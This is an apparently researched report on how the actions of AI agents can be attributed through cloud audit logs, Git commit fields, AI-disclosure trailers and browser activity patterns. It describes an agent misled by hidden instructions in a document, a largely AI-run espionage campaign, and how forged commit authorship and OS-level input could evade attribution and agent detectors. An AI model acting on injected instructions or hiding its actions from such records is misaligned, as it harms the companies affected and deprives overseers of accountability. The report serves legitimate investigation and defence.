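South later edited the OpenID Foundation's paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which reaches a similar position and adds cases that the three tokens don't cover well. An agent may alternate between working for itself and working for a user. The cleanup agent might check storage every night on its own and delete a bucket for Ana when she asks. The paper therefore recommends that agents have their own credentials, permissions and audit trails, as well as delegated ones. The log entry has to show whether the agent was acting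 for itself or for a user, because an empty user field could mean that no user was involved or that somebody failed to record one.

Attributing the actions of agents that work for a group is harder still. Suppose the cleanup agent is in a team's chat channel, where Ana asks for a cleanup and a colleague adds "include the old reports". According to the paper, OAuth was designed for individual users and no popular protocol supports such shared agents. Logging the agent's own identity would be accurate, but finding out who made the request would depend on the chat history.

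### Agents that visit other people's websites

Inside one company, an administrator can decide what every agent's name means. But a shop or bank that gets a request from an unknown agent can't look the agent up in the sender's directory.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and giving those who deal with it access to related information. They compare this with aircraft, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. After an incident, they want investigators to be able to find out whom to investigate, and anyone affected to find out whom to contact to shut the system down. In the shop's log, the equivalent would be a run identifier with a way to reach the operator. Chan and colleagues consider IDs most justified where a system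 could do a lot of damage, for example by making payments or contacting people, so they don't suggest identifying every chatbot conversation.

Signed web requests are a more limited measure that sites can already use. An IETF draft for bots and agents builds on a standard for signing web messages. The agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. Simplified, a signed request includes these lines:

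```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1791381731;expires=1791381791;
  keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mV3t...:
```

The site fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then log that whoever holds the key of agent.example sent the request, which is much better evidence than a user-agent line that anybody can type. But the signature covers only the parts listed in the second line. Here "@authority" means the site's address, so the signature doesn't show which page the agent asked for, and the site would have only its own log as evidence of that.

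Signed requests could help when the agent uses Ana's logged-in session, where a token can't. If the vendor hosts the agent's browser and signs its requests, the bank receives both Ana's session cookie and the vendor's signature. The cookie identifies Ana as the subject, and the signature is evidence that the vendor's agent was the actor. An agent that drives the browser on Ana's own laptop may not sign anything, so its requests look like hers. The signature also identifies only the vendor's key, which thousands of customers' agents may share, so it doesn't identify a particular run.

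### What Microsoft and AWS offer

Microsoft Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as a company's employees. A developer creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and makes individual agent identities from it. Each identity has a sponsor. The blueprint holds the credential, which the software that runs the agents uses to get tokens for the individual identities. The sign-in log can show the agent identity and its blueprint, and also Ana when the agent makes a request for her.

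This is close to the deployment identity described above, with the blueprint representing the product or design. Its weakness is that software holding the blueprint's credential can get a token for any agent identity made from that blueprint. If the software mixes up two agents, or someone steals the credential, the log will contain a valid entry for the wrong agent. Premise 3 then depends on how well the operator protects the blueprint.

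AWS offered agent identities before its latest announcement. According to an AWS post, its AgentCore Identity service lets developers create identities for agents and stores the temporary tokens that users grant them for outside services, such as Google, in a vault. AWS also advises customers to use ordinary roles to identify agents. At the lowest of AWS's maturity levels, agents authenticate with shared keys, and audit trails don't clearly separate their actions from people's. At the next level, each agent has a dedicated role with a consistent name and tags. A company can do this today, and the role's name in CloudTrail would then identify the deployment, as long as no person or other program uses the role.

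AWS announced IAM for Agents, a service for agent and sub-agent identities, at its annual conference on 1 December 2026. ITPro reported that each identity will have its own credentials. inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* adds that the identity is cryptographically verifiable and replaces agents' use of an employee's permissions. If sub-agents do get separate identities, CloudTrail could distinguish Ana's four helpers. Steele's method can do so only if the software gives each helper its own session identifier.

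AWS has published little about how this works. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), a news article written the day after the announcement, found no price, no date for general availability and no account of how the new identities relate to existing roles. The relationship to roles matters most for the log, because the agent could appear in the main identity fields if its identity replaces the role. If the identity is an extra label on a role session, an investigator would have to know where to look for it, and services that use older log formats might not record it.

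KBY also quotes AWS's aim of giving each agent its own identity "with no more access than the person it's working for". To enforce that limit, AWS would need to know which agent and which person are behind each request, so it should be able to log both, though it may not do so.

Another AWS service, released two days earlier, may result in logs that identify the person but not the agent. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に* (2026) describes IAM Credential Broker, which obtains credentials for outside systems such as Snowflake, Salesforce and Microsoft's cloud. An agent working for a particular user gets only that user's access, and the outside system can apply permissions and keep its audit trail by user. This is better than a shared key because Ana's name appears in place of a service account's. But if the outside system logs only the user, Ana will again seem to have acted alone. The entries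 also don't show that she was present, because she approves the access once and the broker then renews the token in the background.

The table compares what each approach could contribute to a log entry for the deleted bucket, if the receiving service stores everything it gets.

| Approach | Could name | Often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated role or service account | the deployment | Ana and the run |
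| SPIFFE | the program, as the operator has named it | Ana |
| South and colleagues | Ana, the agent and the terms of delegation | the run, unless the agent's token identifies it |
| Chan and colleagues | one instance, with information about it | Ana, unless the operator discloses her name |
| Signed web request | the holder of the operator's key | the run, and Ana if she isn't logged in |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | the agent identity, its blueprint and sometimes Ana | the run |
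| AWS IAM for Agents | the agent and the sub-agent | AWS has not published the log format |

The OpenID paper warns that vendors could develop separate, proprietary identity systems, which would leave developers to integrate each one and companies to maintain several security models. Separate systems would also make investigations harder. An agent that deletes a bucket on AWS and a file on a Microsoft service could have an unrelated identity in each log, and only the operator's record of the run would connect them.

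### Standards still in progress

Common standards could reduce this problem, but official work on them is at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which develops practical security guidance with companies, has published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, it set out five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation, so it would not have helped a company choose between one identity per deployment and one per run. Their review also lists an AI Agent Standards Initiative that another NIST centre, CAISI, started in February.

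International experts have agreed that agents should be identifiable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make "traceable identity" one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting on AI safety in May. Auditability is a separate principle, which makes sense because an agent can have an identity that no log records. The main statement also lists infrastructure for identifying and authenticating agents among its research priorities, so its contributors evidently don't consider the problem solved. The consensus is a scientific document and doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the principles.

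### Too many identities to manage

Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. ITPro cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in software identities. An administrator who is behind on reviewing old service accounts may reasonably object to adding an identity for every agent, run and sub-agent.

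If 500 engineers each start an agent ten times a day, and each run starts four sub-agents, the company has 25,000 new runs and sub-agents daily. It couldn't review 25,000 accounts a day, but a run needs an identifier and a credential that expires, not an account with its own permissions. The company could keep one reviewed identity for the deployment and record each run and sub-agent as a database row. That would add up to 2.25 million rows in 90 days, a small table by audit log standards.

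This reply works only if the company maintains the record that gives the identifiers their meaning. Only 21% of respondents had a real-time registry, and another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents. The alliance also reported gaps in how organisations retire agents. Retired deployments cause the most trouble, because somebody else may be able to use an old agent identity that still works. Their actions would then appear in the log as those of, for example, a cleanup agent that the company thinks it shut down last year.

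Issuing identities automatically doesn't create such a record. The OpenID paper criticises open registration in the Model Context Protocol because any program could register itself with a tool server and get credentials, which produced a large number of anonymous clients. Each had its own identifier, but the tool server had no information about who was behind it.

Responsibility for the record is also unclear at many companies. In the Aembit survey, 28% of respondents named the security team as the main owner of agents' identities and access, 21% the developers and 19% the IT department. Only 9% named the team that manages identities for everybody else. Giving each agent its own identity seems unlikely to help an investigator if nobody knows which team keeps the record.

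### An identity doesn't vouch for conduct

A verified identity shows which agent made a request, but not whether the request was sensible. Otsuka and colleagues put particular weight on this objection. Text that an agent reads on a web page can change its instructions while its credential, model and name stay the same. In their phrase, the workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes the related point that knowing which agent made a request doesn't establish that the agent had authority to make it for a particular person or task.

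Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what observers see it do, together with the degree of confidence that the two match. They conclude that no present technology provides this and that more engineering alone won't provide it.

This is an attractive account of what would make agents trustworthy, but it is too demanding as a requirement for attribution. Ana's staff badge also doesn't guarantee her conduct, yet it is still useful for finding out who entered the building. An investigator can establish that run-7f3a of the cleanup agent deleted the billing bucket, and that hidden instructions in a document led it to do so. The second finding is about premise 4 and doesn't undermine the first.

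A good record is a weaker reason to trust an agent than a person. Ana's ten years of careful work give her colleagues some reason to trust her next decision, but last week's log entries for cleanup-agent may come from a different model with different instructions. A company that wants to use past behaviour to decide what an agent may do has to group the log entries by configuration and start a new record after each significant change.

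People may also read too much into the word "verifiable". A manager who sees that a cryptographically verified agent requested the deletion may assume that somebody checked the request, when the verification covered only the credential.

### What an agent's identifier reveals about a person

An agent that works for one person produces a record of that person's life or work. If Ana's personal agent used the same identifier at a pharmacy, a newspaper and a bank, the three could combine their logs and link all the requests to one customer. They could do this without knowing her name, which the bank could then supply. The identifier would work like a tracking cookie that she couldn't clear, and a signature would make it more reliable than most cookies.

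A vendor can avoid this by having all customers' agents share one key, so that a site can tell only that a request came from some customer's agent. This hides Ana roughly as a shared service account does, and it has the same drawback. If an agent attacks the site, the site's operator has to ask the vendor which customer's agent was responsible.

An intermediate solution is to give each agent a different identifier at each site and have the vendor keep the list that links them. OpenID Connect, the login standard that extends OAuth, already has such identifiers for people, so that two sites can't match a user by comparing them. The pharmacy could still recognise the same agent on its next visit and block it after misconduct, while the bank would see an unrelated identifier. Changing the identifier for every run would protect Ana further, but the pharmacy could then block only the run that had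 misbehaved. Neither method stops the two sites from matching other details, such as a delivery or email address that the agent enters on both.

People who run agents on their own computers may have no vendor to hold the list. If every agent had to present an identity, these people would have to register with somebody or sites would turn their agents away. That would be a heavy burden for reading a public web page. Chan and colleagues' narrower aim of identifying agents that pay, contact people or take other consequential actions would not affect most such reading.

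Employees have less choice. The run record above would let Ana's company investigate the deletion, and it would also let her manager see how many tasks she delegates, when she delegates them and how she words them. The company could store the link between a run and a person separately from the other logs and look it up only for an investigation, but it would have to keep that link at least as long as it keeps the storage log.

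## Author, committer and signer: who changed the code

Suppose Ana's company doesn't let anyone delete storage by hand. It lists its buckets in a configuration file, and a deployment program creates and deletes buckets to match. The agent removes the billing bucket's line from the file, and about four minutes later the program deletes the bucket. The storage log names the program's service account, no matter who edited the file. To find out who did, an investigator has to read the file's history in Git, the system most programmers use to record changes to code.

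A cloud provider writes its own audit log, mostly from credentials it has checked. In Git, the person or program that makes a change also writes most of the record of that change. Premise 1, that the record is true, therefore needs more testing here than it did for the cloud logs.

### Author, committer and pusher

Git calls a saved change a commit. If Ana's agent were Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its commit might look like this:

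```
tree 5f1c...
parent a93e...
author Ana <ana@example.com> 1791381500 +0000
committer Ana <ana@example.com> 1791381500 +0000

Remove unused storage

Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

"Tree" points to the state of all the files after the change, and "parent" to the previous commit. The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the one who added it to this repository's history. They differ when, for example, a contributor emails a change to a maintainer (someone who looks after part of the code and decides what goes in) and the maintainer commits it.

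Git copies both names from settings on the machine and doesn't check them. Anybody can override them:

```
git -c user.name="Bob" -c user.email="bob@example.com" \
  commit --author="Ana <ana@example.com>" -m "Remove unused storage"
```

This command records Ana as the author and Bob as the committer, whoever runs it. The caller can also choose the times. Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, sets four environment variables so that Git records "Claude Code" as both author and committer whenever the agent commits. His history is more accurate than Ana's but just as easy to forge, because Git doesn't verify Anthropic's email address with Anthropic. He could put the same address on a commit he had typed himself.

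Git also computes an identifier for each commit from the lines above, so changing the author's name later changes that commit's identifier and those of all the commits that follow. Colleagues with copies of the history would notice. This protects a record once it is written, but doesn't show whether the original name was correct.

The pusher is the account that uploads commits to a shared server such as GitHub, and a single push may contain commits by several authors. A commit has no field for the pusher. The server records it in its own log, based on the credential the uploading program presented. The pusher is thus the closest equivalent in code history to the account in a cloud log, and it fails in the same way. If the agent pushes with Ana's token, the server correctly records Ana's account, but premise 3 is false.

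### Signatures and the "Verified" badge

Git can attach a digital signature to a commit. Ana's private key signs the whole text of the commit, and anyone with her public key can check that this key signed exactly this text. But a valid signature doesn't make the text true, because Bob could validly sign a commit that names Ana as the author.

GitHub shows a "Verified" badge on a signed commit if the signature matches a key registered to a GitHub account and the committer's email address belongs to that account. The badge therefore concerns the committer, while most readers look first at the author. GitHub changes the label to "Partially verified" if the author is someone else who has turned on "vigilant mode", a setting that flags unsigned work under their name. If Ana hasn't turned it on, GitHub labels Bob's commit in her name "Verified".

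GitHub also uses its own key to sign commits that people make on its website. An agent that edits the file in Ana's logged-in browser session would produce a verified commit even if Ana had never owned a signing key. Here the signature means that GitHub's server made the commit for her account.

An agent on Ana's laptop can usually sign commits with her key. Many programmers set Git to sign every commit automatically, and a background program keeps the key unlocked so that they don't have to type a passphrase each time. When the agent runs an ordinary commit command, Git signs with Ana's key and GitHub adds the badge. The signature makes the entry look like stronger evidence, but it doesn't support premise 3. A security key that Ana must touch for each signature would show that somebody was at the laptop, but not that they had read the change. Giving the agent its own key and GitHub account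 is more useful, because the committer and the badge would then both identify the agent.

Keyless signing replaces the long-lived key with a login. In Gitsign, part of the open-source project Sigstore, it works like this:

1. The signing program creates a temporary key pair.
2. Ana logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or her company's login service.
3. A certificate authority issues a certificate that connects the temporary key to her email address for about ten minutes.
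4. The program signs the commit, enters the signature in a public log and discards the key.

Later readers check the log to confirm that the signature dates from those ten minutes. No key file remains for an agent to find afterward, which considerably reduces the opportunity for misuse. An agent that runs while Ana is logged in can still sign as Ana. Automated systems can also get certificates, which name the automated job instead of a person. If a company ran the cleanup agent as such a job, the signed commit wouldn't mention Ana's key. The drawback is that the public log keeps email addresses permanently.

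### Trailers and the sign-off line

A trailer is a labelled line at the end of a commit message, like "Co-Authored-By" in the example, which GitHub uses to credit the named party next to the author. Trailers are part of the message, so whoever writes it can add, alter or delete them until the commit is final. A signature then covers them along with the rest of the commit, whether or not they are accurate.

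The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, relies on another trailer, "Signed-off-by". With this line a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Despite its name, the line contains no cryptographic signature. The commit that added the kernel's rules on AI assistance (Levin, 2025) has two sign-offs, one by Levin and one by Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation. The emailed form of this commit names the author but not the committer. The sign-offs show that Levin submitted the text and that Corbet accepted it and passed it on.

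A sign-off bears on premise 4 more directly than any field in a cloud log, because the person who adds it claims to stand behind the change. The current version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, since "only humans can legally certify" the DCO. The person who submits the change must review all AI-generated code, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. (The section on law covers what that responsibility means in court.) An agent could still break the rule, because Git has a one-letter option that adds the line, so readers have to trust that Ana, and not her agent, used it.

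### How coding agents mark their commits

Most of what a repository shows about agents depends on their makers' default settings. According to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, Claude Code adds a co-author trailer naming the model unless the user sets "attribution" to false. VelvetShark, a blog that checked the settings in November 2026, confirms this and reports that Claude also appears among the repository's contributors on GitHub. The trailer doesn't identify the run, and the previous section found the model to be the least useful identity for tracing an incident.

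In Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, the setting is called "commit_attribution". *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a team can store the setting with its code so that everybody gets the same trailer, or use different trailers for different ways of working. Vaughan's example labels commits from an automated pipeline "Codex CI" and leaves exploratory work unlabelled. A blank value removes the trailer. In March 2026, administrators couldn't stop engineers from doing that, because Codex didn't let companies enforce the setting.

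| Tool | Mark by default | How a user removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | co-author trailer with the model's name | set "attribution" to false |
| Codex (command line) | co-author trailer, whose text the user can change | leave "commit_attribution" blank |
| Copilot in VS Code | none, after a reversal in 2026 | already off; a user can switch it on |

Even an enforced setting would control only what the agent writes. Ana can edit the message before she pushes, and the finished commit won't show that a trailer was removed.

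### A mark that appeared without an AI

The last row of the table relates to a default setting that Microsoft changed in 2026 in its code editor, VS Code. The new default credited Copilot, the editor's built-in AI assistant, as a co-author. heise online's *WTF* reported that several users found Copilot credited in commits for which they hadn't used it. When the magazine's staff tried version 1.118 on a Mac, the setting was "chatAndAgent", though nobody had chosen it.

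Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised for switching the feature on with too little scrutiny. He denied any ill intent and pointed out that many similar tools do the same. It's FOSS reported that the fix turned the setting off again and corrected the faulty detection that had credited Copilot when it wasn't in use.

Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who complained that the change was easy to miss and could make it look as if they used an AI their company hadn't approved. The worry is reasonable, because the false line was in a commit under the user's own name. If the user signed commits automatically, the signature would have covered that line too, and an employer checking the history against its list of approved tools would have found what looked like signed proof that the user had used an unapproved one.

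This mistake is rarer than an agent working invisibly, and Microsoft corrected it. But when software adds a co-author line without showing it to the person who commits, the line is weaker evidence than the admission it appears to be.

### The Linux kernel drops its disclosure rule

Kernel developers tried to make disclosure a project rule so that it wouldn't depend on each tool's defaults. The debate began in 2025 over proposed configuration files with instructions for coding assistants. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported that Lorenzo Stoakes, a maintainer, wanted an official policy first, because adding the files without one would signal to the public that the project welcomed AI-written changes. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin then took on writing the policy but didn't commit to enforcing it.

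From January 2026, the documentation asked for an "Assisted-by" trailer on any change made with an advanced coding tool. It has changed twice since:

| Version of the rule | Requested line | What a later reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| from January 2026 | Assisted-by: agent name and model version | which agent and model, if the contributor complied |
| from summer 2026 | Assisted-by: LLM | that some language model helped |
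| by early November 2026 | none | nothing, unless the contributor explains in prose |

Christian Brauner, a maintainer, proposed the shorter line in July because the full one gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), who circulated the change, mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the trailer from changes before applying them. A contributor could therefore honestly include the trailer and the history would still not show it. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that it was easy to teach an agent to describe its part, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". His format gives more information about who did what than the model's version number did, but it didn't become part of the rule.

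Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to go further and remove the trailer. He thought too few people followed the rule and nobody had explained why the kernel wanted the information. Pinchart (2026), founder of the software company Ideas on Board, pointed out that a separate document still asked contributors to disclose code-generating tools, so removing the trailer alone wouldn't end that duty.

Layton's side won in October, at the invitation-only Maintainers Summit in Prague. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it and kept quiet, partly for fear of a backlash. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" trailer instead. The idea has merit, because a person who adds that line is claiming not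 to have used AI, whereas a missing "Assisted-by" line doesn't show whether they did.

Pinchart objected that people learn from a rule what the project expects, even if some of them cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created both Linux and Git, parodied the idea of judging competence by tools by saying that anyone who wanted to do so should give up compilers and write in assembler. "I expect people to understand what they are doing," he wrote. Summit participants suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of changes, to explain how they made a change.

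Torvalds is probably right for the kernel's own purposes, since the project mainly needs a person who will answer for each change, and the sign-off identifies one. For an investigator trying to establish which software wrote a line, the loss is modest but real, because the trailer was good evidence when it was there and few people had a reason to add it falsely. Cover letters can hold much more. In October, Torvalds published an experimental set of kernel changes with a note that Claude Code had written the code and tests, done the review and produced the first draft of the text under his direction. An investigator could learn more about premises 3 and 4 from that note than from any trailer, but such notes are hard to search and usually stay in the mailing list's archive.

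Other projects have stricter rules. NetBSD, another free operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that the computer maker System76 has banned AI content from COSMIC, its desktop software. Mesa, a graphics project, requires people to understand the generated code they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). A ban may well reduce the amount of generated code, but it also gives anyone who breaks it a strong reason to remove the trailer, so a commit history without agent marks is weak evidence that people have obeyed the ban.

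### Counting agents by their marks

Researchers rely on the same marks to estimate how much code agents write. LWN found an "Assisted-by" line on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes accepted for the Linux 7.3 kernel up to the seventh release candidate, or about 10%. At the summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics drivers, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models.

Airlie counted people, a count that would include a contributor who once asked a model to explain an old driver, while LWN counted changes. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show that eight out of nine AI-written changes went unmarked, although LWN thinks the true share of assisted changes is much higher than 10%.

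The largest collection of agents' work is AIDev, a dataset by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025). It covers pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits into a project, and contains 932,791 of them from 116,211 GitHub repositories. The researchers searched for traces that five agents leave. Devin, for example, opens pull requests from its own account, Codex used branches whose names began with "codex/", and Claude Code left its co-author line. The counts by agent were:

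| Agent | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 87.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 5.4% |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 3.5% |
| Devin | 29,744 | 3.2% |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 0.6% |

The table mostly shows how visible each agent was to this search, not how much people used it in 2025. Codex could create the branch and the pull request itself, and left a searchable name every time. Claude Code typically worked on the user's own computer, and the user might push the commits without a pull request, or write the pull request by hand and leave no trace of the agent in it.

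Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for similar traces in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% had adopted an agent. They also found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. Missing marks should affect a per-project adoption rate less than a count of commits, because a project where agents commit every day is likely to have at least one marked commit. But the adoption rate is a poor guide to how much of each project the agents wrote.

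Missing marks lower all these totals. They also distort comparisons, because a study that treats every unmarked change as human work misclassifies the unmarked agent changes. If people removed marks at random, this would make agents and humans look more alike than they are, but the removal probably isn't random. Torvalds (2026) argued in January that people who send careless AI-generated changes "aren't going to document their patches as such". If he is right, marked changes come disproportionately from careful contributors, so such a study will make agents' work look better than it is. It will also make human work look worse, because it counts the careless AI-generated changes as human.

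Counting trailers can also overstate agents' work. In the VS Code episode, Copilot was added to commits it had no part in, and a trailer counts the same whether the agent wrote a whole file or corrected one comment. Changes in the count over time can mislead too. When a vendor turns trailers on by default, the number of marked commits can jump within a week even though nobody has changed how they work. The kernel's count will presumably fall sharply now that the documentation no longer asks for the trailer. Recognising agents by their coding style might identify some of the unmarked work, and the next section considers that evidence.

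### Half rewritten, and merged into one

Suppose the agent drafts the change to the bucket list and Ana rewrites half of it before anyone else sees it. Git records one author per commit. If she amends the agent's commit, Git updates the committer but keeps the original author, so under Tietze's settings her lines would appear under "Claude Code". If she copies the parts she likes into a new commit, the whole change appears under her name.

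A trailer doesn't settle it either. In another message in the kernel's July discussion, a participant listed several levels of help and asked which of them called for the trailer. They ranged from a change that a model wrote in one attempt, to one that a person reviewed line by line, to a fix that a person wrote by hand after a model had helped to reproduce the fault. Hildenbrand (2026), a maintainer who reviews such changes, complained that without a trailer he couldn't tell whether or how the contributor had used a model, and that with one he still couldn't tell how.

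Ana can avoid the problem by committing the agent's draft untouched and making her corrections in a second commit. An investigator could then trace the deleted bucket to the right commit by searching the history for the one that removed the line. Git's "blame" command isn't enough for this, because it shows the last commit to touch each remaining line and has no entry for a deleted one. It can also mislead when Ana only changes the spacing of a line the agent wrote, because it then attributes the line to her.

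Many teams deliberately discard this distinction when they merge. A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one to keep the project's history short. Suppose Ana's pull request has two commits by her and three by the agent, the second of which removes the billing bucket. The squash produces a single commit that removes the bucket and includes the changes from the other four commits. GitHub normally credits the other commit authors as co-authors, but the person who merges can edit the message and delete the credits. The five original signatures don't carry over, since each covers a commit that isn't in the main history. GitHub signs the new commit with its own key and marks it "Verified", even though it contains less information about who did what than the original commits.

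A study that counts commits will count the agent's three commits as one or none, depending on the message. The originals usually remain on the pull request's page, where an investigator can find the commit that removed the line. If it has the agent's trailer, the investigator next needs to know what Ana asked for, which is in a conversation on her laptop. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* gave 30 days as the default period for keeping those transcripts, while the commit will remain for years.

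## Human or automated: what activity patterns show

An agent that works in Ana's logged-in browser has no token, role or commit trailer of its own, so every field in the log points to her. An investigator testing premise 3 can still look for patterns in the activity, which may show that software sent the requests, that a language model was directing the software, or which agent it was. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and an investigator can easily draw one from evidence that supports only another.

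### What a server can observe

| Trace | A person | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and request rate | reads and decides between actions, at uneven intervals | can send several requests a second, or pause at each step while the model produces its next action |
| Order of actions | opens pages out of curiosity, goes back, gets distracted | often goes straight to what the task needs, or works down a list from the top |
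| Working hours | sleeps and takes days off | can work at any hour |
| Error recovery | reads the message, then asks a colleague or gives up | tends to retry at once, often with a changed request |
| Client software | uses a browser with that computer's fonts and screen size | may run in a hosted browser that reports an odd mix of details |
| Typing and pointer | types unevenly, makes mistakes, moves the pointer continuously | may paste text or fill a field directly, and click without moving the pointer |

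Every row has ordinary exceptions. Ana may work at 3 a.m. before a deadline, and an agent she starts every morning will be active during office hours.

Ordinary server logs contain the times of requests and the name of the client software. They include typing and pointer movement only if a script in the page records them and sends them to the server. Ana's company could add such a script to its own web applications, but for the storage console it would depend on what the cloud provider collects.

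### Request rates and the 2025 espionage campaign

A high request rate is good evidence that software sent the requests, because nobody opens five pages a second by hand. (The investigator has to leave out requests that a page sends by itself as it loads.)

Anthropic relied partly on this evidence in November 2025, when it announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the tempo, number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the rate as thousands per second, then corrected it the next day.

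The tempo doesn't by itself prove "the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance", although the report claims it does. The attackers used ordinary network scanners and password crackers, and a person can start a scan that sends thousands of requests with one command and no language model. Anthropic had better evidence because it supplied the model and could see what the attackers had asked it to do. An attacked company with only its own logs could have concluded that software was at work but not that Claude was choosing the steps.

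PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that outside experts doubted the estimate. The figure depends heavily on what one counts. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the AI did nearly all the work in that sequence, but people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. A victim's log would not show those decisions, because approving an attack sends nothing to the target.

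A low request rate is much less informative. Suppose the log of Ana's browser session contains these lines before the deletion:

```
14:01:46  GET   /storage?page=1
14:01:52  GET   /storage?page=2
14:01:59  GET   /storage/billing/reports
14:02:11  POST  /storage/billing/reports/delete
```

Ana could easily have worked at this speed, but so could an agent that looks at each page and waits several seconds for its model to choose the next click.

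### Telling people from agents in a browser

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested in *FP-Agent* whether a website could tell people from agents by recording more than request times. They built a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers, giving 546 human sessions. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify whether each session came from a person or from one of the seven agents, and if so which one.

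F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of a detector's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it catches). The classifier's F1 score was 0.82 with browser details alone, such as fonts and screen size, and 0.999 with typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

Browser details did worse because an agent on somebody's computer mostly reports that computer's details. Three of the agents had identical details on the same Mac, and an agent in Ana's browser could likewise look the same as Ana. No student shared details with an agent in the experiment, but the students had used their own machines, and Wang and colleagues warn that such matches could happen in practice.

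The agents behaved very differently from the students. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Claude filled in text fields without any keystrokes, and when instructed to type, it left less than a millisecond between keys. The students typed far more slowly and unevenly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. All the agents scrolled in jumps.

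*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, trained to classify visitors as either human or bot, on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Three detectors classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every session, but only because scrolling and mouse events happened to be missing. New detectors with "agent" as a third category caught every agent session.

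The new detectors identified even agents whose pointer followed recorded human movements. Playwright triggers clicks through the browser's control interface, so it doesn't produce the stream of small events that a person using a mouse does. The frequency of mouse movement events and the variation in click length were enough to identify the agents.

These results probably won't hold up as well elsewhere. The human data came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the researchers recorded the agent data themselves. They showed that the difference in tasks didn't explain the result, but the two groups were also recorded with different software, which may account for part of the perfect separation. The study also covers only one model working through Playwright. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that agents that send input through the operating system would probably escape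 the detector.

A cruder comparison can also miss an agent. In *Whose Agent Are You* (2026), most agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, but one called Skyvern looked human when the researchers compared only the number of key presses and the amount of mouse movement per session. It could still be detected because it submitted text without pressing any keys.

### Script or language model

Choudhary and colleagues describe their detector as identifying automation software, not an agent's reasoning. They had expected the pauses in which a model chooses its next action to help identify agents, but the detector still caught every agent after they removed all measurements of those pauses. Programmers also use Playwright to test websites with ordinary scripts that involve no language model. The "bots" in the study were samples generated from statistical distributions, so the study doesn't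 establish whether the detector could tell a real Playwright script from Claude.

One way to detect a language model is to ask the visitor something and time the reply. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot, a decoy server that attackers can log in to and explore, with instructions for language models hidden in its files and other parts of the system. If a visitor follows the instructions and replies within a second or two, the researchers infer that it is a language-model agent. This inference rests on the paper's stated assumptions that scripts can't answer human-like questions and that people can't reply as quickly as models.

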